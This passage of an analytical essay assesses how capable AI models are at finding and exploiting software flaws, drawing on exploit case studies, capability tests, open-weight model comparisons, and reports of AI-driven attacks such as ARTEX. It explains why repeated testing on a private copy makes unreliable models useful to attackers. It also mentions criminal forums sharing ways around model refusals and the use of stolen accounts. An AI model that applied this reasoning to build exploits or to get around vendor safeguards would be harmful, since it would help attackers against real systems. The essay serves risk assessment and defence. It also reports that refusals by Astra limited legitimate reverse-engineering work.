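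It's also unclear how much of this reasoning Mythos Preview did. Calif credits Dang with finding the flaws but also writes that the model discovered them quickly because they belonged to known classes. Presumably he found them with its help. The model then helped throughout the exploit's development, but Calif says that bypassing a defence as new as MIE without human help "can be tricky", and that its experts contributed here. Calif therefore credits the model mainly with recognising familiar kinds of mistakes, and attributes much of the work on MIE to its experts.

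Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built root exploits for Linux and other operating systems by itself. This is compatible with Calif's report, in which the model needed more help, if the difficulty was MIE, since the model's training data probably contained little about it. Calif's team doesn't provide a transcript that would show which ideas came from the model and which from the team.

Five days is fast for this sort of exploit. Comparing it with the five years that Apple spent on the defence, as some reports do, is unfair to Apple, because the defence has to hold on every path and Calif needed only one. The case also does not show how much time the model saved, because nobody had the same experts try without it. In July, Calif published the two flaws as a challenge for people, models and mixed teams. If a model attempted the challenge alone, without having seen Calif's solution, the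 result would be a much better measure of what Mythos Preview's successors can do unaided.

### Testing in place of prediction

In both cases, the agents or researchers had source code and a machine of their own to experiment on. Accurate prediction therefore mattered less, because they could run each step instead of letting errors build up over a long chain of predictions.

Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. If it has to write the whole exploit without running anything, its chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it can test each step before moving on and try each up to four times, it fails at a step only when all four tries fail, which happens 0.16% of the time. Its chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.9984¹⁰, or about 98%, even though its predictions are no more accurate.

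The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that every failure is visible. Failures are easier to see in kernels than in processor side channels, because a kernel often crashes when something goes wrong, and a debugger can show what the registers and memory held at that moment. Even memory tagging can help, because a blocked access on a researcher's own Mac points to the step that went wrong. Apple describes Arm's original feature as a tool for finding memory bugs.

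The assumption that the tries are independent is the weaker one. A model that misunderstands a defence may make the same mistake on all four tries, and more testing won't help until it has a new idea. That may be why Calif's experts mattered more for getting past MIE than for finding the flaws. The ten new techniques that OpenAI reports are relevant here because they would mean that agents sometimes find new ideas themselves.

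Source code shows the agent what the kernel is supposed to do and where to look, so the agent needs the machine only for details such as where the data ends up in memory. All of Linux is open source, and so are the two Apple components with the flaws that Calif used. An agent with only a stripped binary would first have to work out what the code does and where to look, as in SRE-Bench, but for a far larger program.

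## What the remaining failures mean for misuse

Models still get exact low-level details wrong. They make mistakes in long calculations when a binary has no symbol names, seldom predict hardware numbers correctly, and sometimes attribute a fault in their own code to the chip. This seems to limit how much they can help an attacker. An exploit for a memory error depends on details such as the distance between two objects in memory, and one wrong number usually makes it fail. On this view, a model that gets such details wrong is useful only to someone skilled enough to correct it, and that person could probably manage without it.

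### Why an attacker can tolerate mistakes

A model that often fails can still help an attacker, who needs only one success. An attacker with a copy of the target can test every attempt on it and keep the exploit that works. If a model succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, ten attempts produce at least one working exploit 97% of the time.

An analyst who asks the same model ten times what a piece of malware does might also get three right answers, but has no such check to identify them. Running the malware on an isolated machine tests some answers, but it can't rule out behaviour that starts only on a certain date or after a command from outside.

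A search that the security company Forescout ran in 2026 shows how testing on a copy of a program filters out mistakes. Forescout used RAPTOR, a set of Claude agents with code scanners, to look for flaws in OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for public Wi-Fi. The search began with 72 alerts, and the agents dismissed 66. Another agent tested the remaining six on a running copy of OpenNDS and found that four were false and two were real flaws that nobody had reported. The four errors mattered little because the program was available to test.

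The reply fails when the attacker has no copy of the target, as with a factory's custom controller or software that runs only on a company's own servers. It also fails when the attacker gets only one attempt, for example because the device erases its keys after a failure. With undocumented hardware, even having a copy may not help much. As the side-channel tests showed, a failed attempt may show only that nothing leaked, and the model can't identify the cause.

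Detection limits the number of attempts on a live target. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until one attempt succeeds or the defenders notice a failure and shut the attacker out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders notice each failure with probability d, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability p / (p + (1 − p)d).

| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Model that succeeds in 30% of attempts | Model that succeeds in 3% |
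|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 38% |
| 20% | 68% | 13% |
| 100% | 30% | 3% |

With no detection, the weaker model still succeeds but takes longer. With a 5% chance of detection, it usually fails, while the stronger model usually succeeds. Low-level accuracy therefore matters a good deal on a monitored system but very little on a private copy. The formula assumes independent attempts, so a model that keeps repeating one mistake will do worse than the formula predicts in every row.

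### Moving an exploit to another server

A test from autumn 2026 shows what happens when the copy and the target differ. Ryan Austin of Calif, the company behind the M5 exploit, had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, which runs about 69% of websites whose server language can be identified. The flaws had a patch, a detailed public explanation and a working exploit for one kind of server. For Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a tester gave five models that exploit and asked them to adapt it to a different server running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Each model had its own isolated target, reachable only through web requests.

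| Model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM 5.3 | Worked locally, failed on the target | over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Didn't complete the first stage | over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Didn't complete the first stage | over 20 h | $4 |

The two closed models succeeded and the three open-weight ones failed. Kimi cost more than Mythos, so the difference wasn't due to money. GLM 5.3 got an exploit working on its own machine, where it could presumably inspect the program after each failure, but never on the target, which returned only web responses.

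In a less controlled trial, Hacktron had Mythos attack a public contest server that held the key to some bitcoin. In under two hours, the model worked out which build of PHP the server ran and had an exploit working on a near-identical local setup. So a strong model can sometimes build the copy of the target that an attacker lacks. But other contestants kept crashing the real server, and after five and a half hours the exploit still hadn't worked there.

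Hacktron's comparison covers one target and apparently one run per model. If each open-weight model had a 30% chance of success, all three would still fail about a third of the time. Hacktron also has a commercial interest, because it uses AI models to find flaws and helped develop one of the exploits it lists as evidence of what frontier models can do. It reports that open models also needed constant guidance on several other hard exploits and almost never produced anything reliable, but it gives no figures.

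### A year of progress

The easier tasks stopped being a barrier between Forescout's 2025 and 2026 tests. Between February and April 2025, Forescout tested more than 50 models, of which 55% failed at basic searches for flaws and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026 it tested eight models on the same four tasks. All eight found both flaws, four wrote the simpler exploit, and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also wrote the harder one.

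These figures exaggerate the change. The 2025 sample included small models and ones sold on criminal forums, while the eight from 2026 were chosen because they seemed promising. The newer models also ran as agents that could use a command line, whereas a researcher carried out the steps for the 2025 models.

Forescout lists five of the 2025 models next to their successors, which allows a fairer comparison. Three of the five produced the simpler exploit with a researcher's help. Two of the five successors produced it alone, two failed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused. The clear improvement in this group is that the newer models need less help, which matters for misuse because Forescout's prompts imitated an inexperienced attacker. Both exploit tasks come from a public hacking game, so the models may have seen solutions.

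The same eight models did far worse on real software. Forescout gave each of them five attempts to find a flaw in an older version of OpenNDS that would let an attacker run code. Five of the 40 attempts found one, seven wrongly reported that there was none, and 28 reported flaws that didn't exist or weren't exploitable. Kimi K2.5 had solved both exploit tasks but failed all five attempts here.

### How far behind open-weight models are

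A company can monitor how people use a model it hosts, ban users and withdraw access, but it can't do this with a model that people have downloaded. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to match closed ones.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Barry at Epoch AI reached a similar estimate with the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

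Open-weight models are also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Where attempts are easy to test, the extra attempts can make up for a lower success rate.

But the gap is larger on the hardest exploits than these averages show. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never ran its own code on any of the 41 browser bugs. The strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step simulated network attack, reaching step 17 on average and completing the attack once in ten attempts.

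Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports much the same pattern. Kimi K3 was steadier than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified success on the company's hardest set of tasks. The argument that weak low-level reasoning limits misuse therefore still partly applies to attackers who have only open-weight models and want to break into a well-defended program. It applies much less to attacks on weakly protected networks. AISI warns that its estimate can't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

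### Who can use the strongest models

OpenAI sorts its models' dangerous abilities into levels under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities.

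AISI has since published independent evidence on the second criterion. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models received a goal and administrator control of the research systems, but no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

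The models had to build and repair their own tools and use knowledge of operating-system internals and cryptography, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them more initial access than intended. The network also had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an attack. The test therefore doesn't show how the models would fare under the kind of detection in the table above.

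Ordinary customers get a weaker version of Astra, which refused so many of SRE-Bench's binaries that the grader could score only 69% of them. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that, according to OpenAI, the public version also has stricter limits and requires separate verification for its hacking functions. Researchers who pass OpenAI's vetting can get more help through a programme called Daybreak, through which Austin used Sol to find the PHP flaws.

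Attackers can get around these barriers. Forescout found criminal forums advertising stolen subscriptions to commercial models and sharing ways around the models' refusals. It also found that newer ChatGPT models had lost popularity there because of stricter rules, which suggests that refusals deter some attackers. Amazon has reported a campaign in which thieves used stolen access keys to pay for the AI models that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A stolen ordinary account still has the public version's restrictions, so stealing a vetted researcher's account would be more serious. Open-weight models restrict attackers even less. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits in the government tests.

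### Attacks so far

Attackers already use agents on a large scale, mostly for work that needs little knowledge of machine code. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a November alert, describes an open-source program that lets language models carry out many stages of a break-in. Various attackers have used it since at least August. In South Korea, they stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a backup service, opened the way to more than 2,250 other organisations. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours.

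ARTEX can use Claude and GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash family, which is cheap and showed no observable safeguards against this kind of work. One model in that family, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, didn't get through the first stage of Hacktron's test. It could still be useful to these attackers, because an attacker who can log in doesn't need a memory-corruption exploit, and Todd points out in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that the intrusions often relied on trust that organisations had already granted.

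The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. The *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), from the software security non-profit OWASP, compared people guiding a model with agents working alone against live targets, and found that both approaches reduced the expertise an attack requires but neither eliminated it. This is compatible with the FBI's claim if beginners succeed mainly against poorly protected systems. The autonomous agents were often noisy and repetitive, while people guiding a model could be quieter. The FBI also describes ARTEX's traffic as noisy, but notes that its speed leaves defenders little time to react.

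The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It doesn't describe what the models did in these attacks, so they are weak evidence about the models' skill with low-level code.

The PHP flaws provide the best evidence that large-scale attacks didn't happen. They affect millions of servers, and Hacktron saw heavy scanning and many attempts to exploit them. One researcher recorded successful attacks on decoy servers. Yet as of 26 October, Hacktron knew of no convincing public evidence of large-scale exploitation, and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had neither flaw in its catalogue of exploited flaws.

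Hacktron suggests that attackers mostly have open-weight models, which can't adapt the exploit to each server. Its test fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Hacktron also points out that break-ins are hard to turn into money and can lead to prison. The catalogue also came only days after the disclosure, and quiet attacks can take much longer to be discovered.

Other events are easy to blame on AI without evidence. In November, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks within a few days of the FBI's alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials hadn't linked any of them to ARTEX, other AI systems or cyberattacks.

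### What defenders lose

Defenders need the same skills, but they often can't check an answer as easily as an attacker can. Malware was the hardest part of SRE-Bench for most models. In the public setting, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19 out of 6 on it and Sol 2.06, although strict grading contributed to the low scores. Astra averaged 5.72 on the malware it didn't refuse. In the runs without safeguards, it failed 30 of its 256 attempts at malware tasks, so an analyst who trusted a single answer would be wrong about 12% of the time. Such a mistake could leave an infection in place or delete the owner's files.

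Volume is a further problem for defenders, who face a stream of new samples, while an attacker pays only for the exploit being developed. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of 732,000 new malicious samples a day. At Astra's average cost of $13.50 per binary in the public test, analysing them all would cost nearly $10 million a day. Nobody would do that, because many samples are variants of known malware, but defenders still have to decide which ones to examine closely.

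Spence and colleagues worry that Astra's refusals limit its usefulness for reverse engineering. Analysts whom the developer has approved can avoid the refusals, but others may have to use a weaker open-weight model, which at least keeps confidential files on their own computers. The restrictions also help defenders, because approved defenders get the strongest models months before attackers can download anything comparable.

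### Which targets stay protected, and for how long

Much of the software that attackers target comes without source code. Spence and colleagues calculate that 46.5% of the known exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue come from vendors that release no source code. They also cite Google's finding that more than 48% of zero-days in 2025 (flaws exploited before a patch existed) were in proprietary enterprise software.

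Models' weakness at reading binaries probably gives the closed-source half of the market only limited protection. The 46.5% counts flaws that attackers did exploit, so missing source code didn't stop them. Some of those flaws may also have required no reverse engineering, for instance because they were mistakes in a web interface. Closed source mainly limits how many people can find and exploit flaws, and good models could remove that limit.

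The remaining failures may no longer limit misuse by anyone with unrestricted access to Astra, at least on programs the size of SRE-Bench's. Open-weight models are far behind. In the public setting, GLM-5.2 fully solved none of the 262 binaries and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved two. If open-weight models trail Astra by the four to seven months AISI gives, they will catch up between January and April 2027. With the longer delay seen in 2025, they would catch up between March and July. These dates are rough and may be too early, since the delay seems longer on the hardest low-level tasks. Understanding a binary is also only the first step in building an exploit.

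Open-source software has less time, because anyone can set up a copy to test an exploit, and OpenAI's agents have already found 948 exploitable flaws in Linux. Its protection depends on how quickly people write and install patches. Czarniak (2026) reports in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that the average time to exploit a flaw has fallen to minus seven days, so exploitation starts, on average, a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could pull that average down, so it may not describe a typical flaw. Even after a patch is released, many systems go without it for months.

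Systems that are hard to copy and closely monitored should stay protected longest. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says AISI's results provide no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the agency thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. It advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them.
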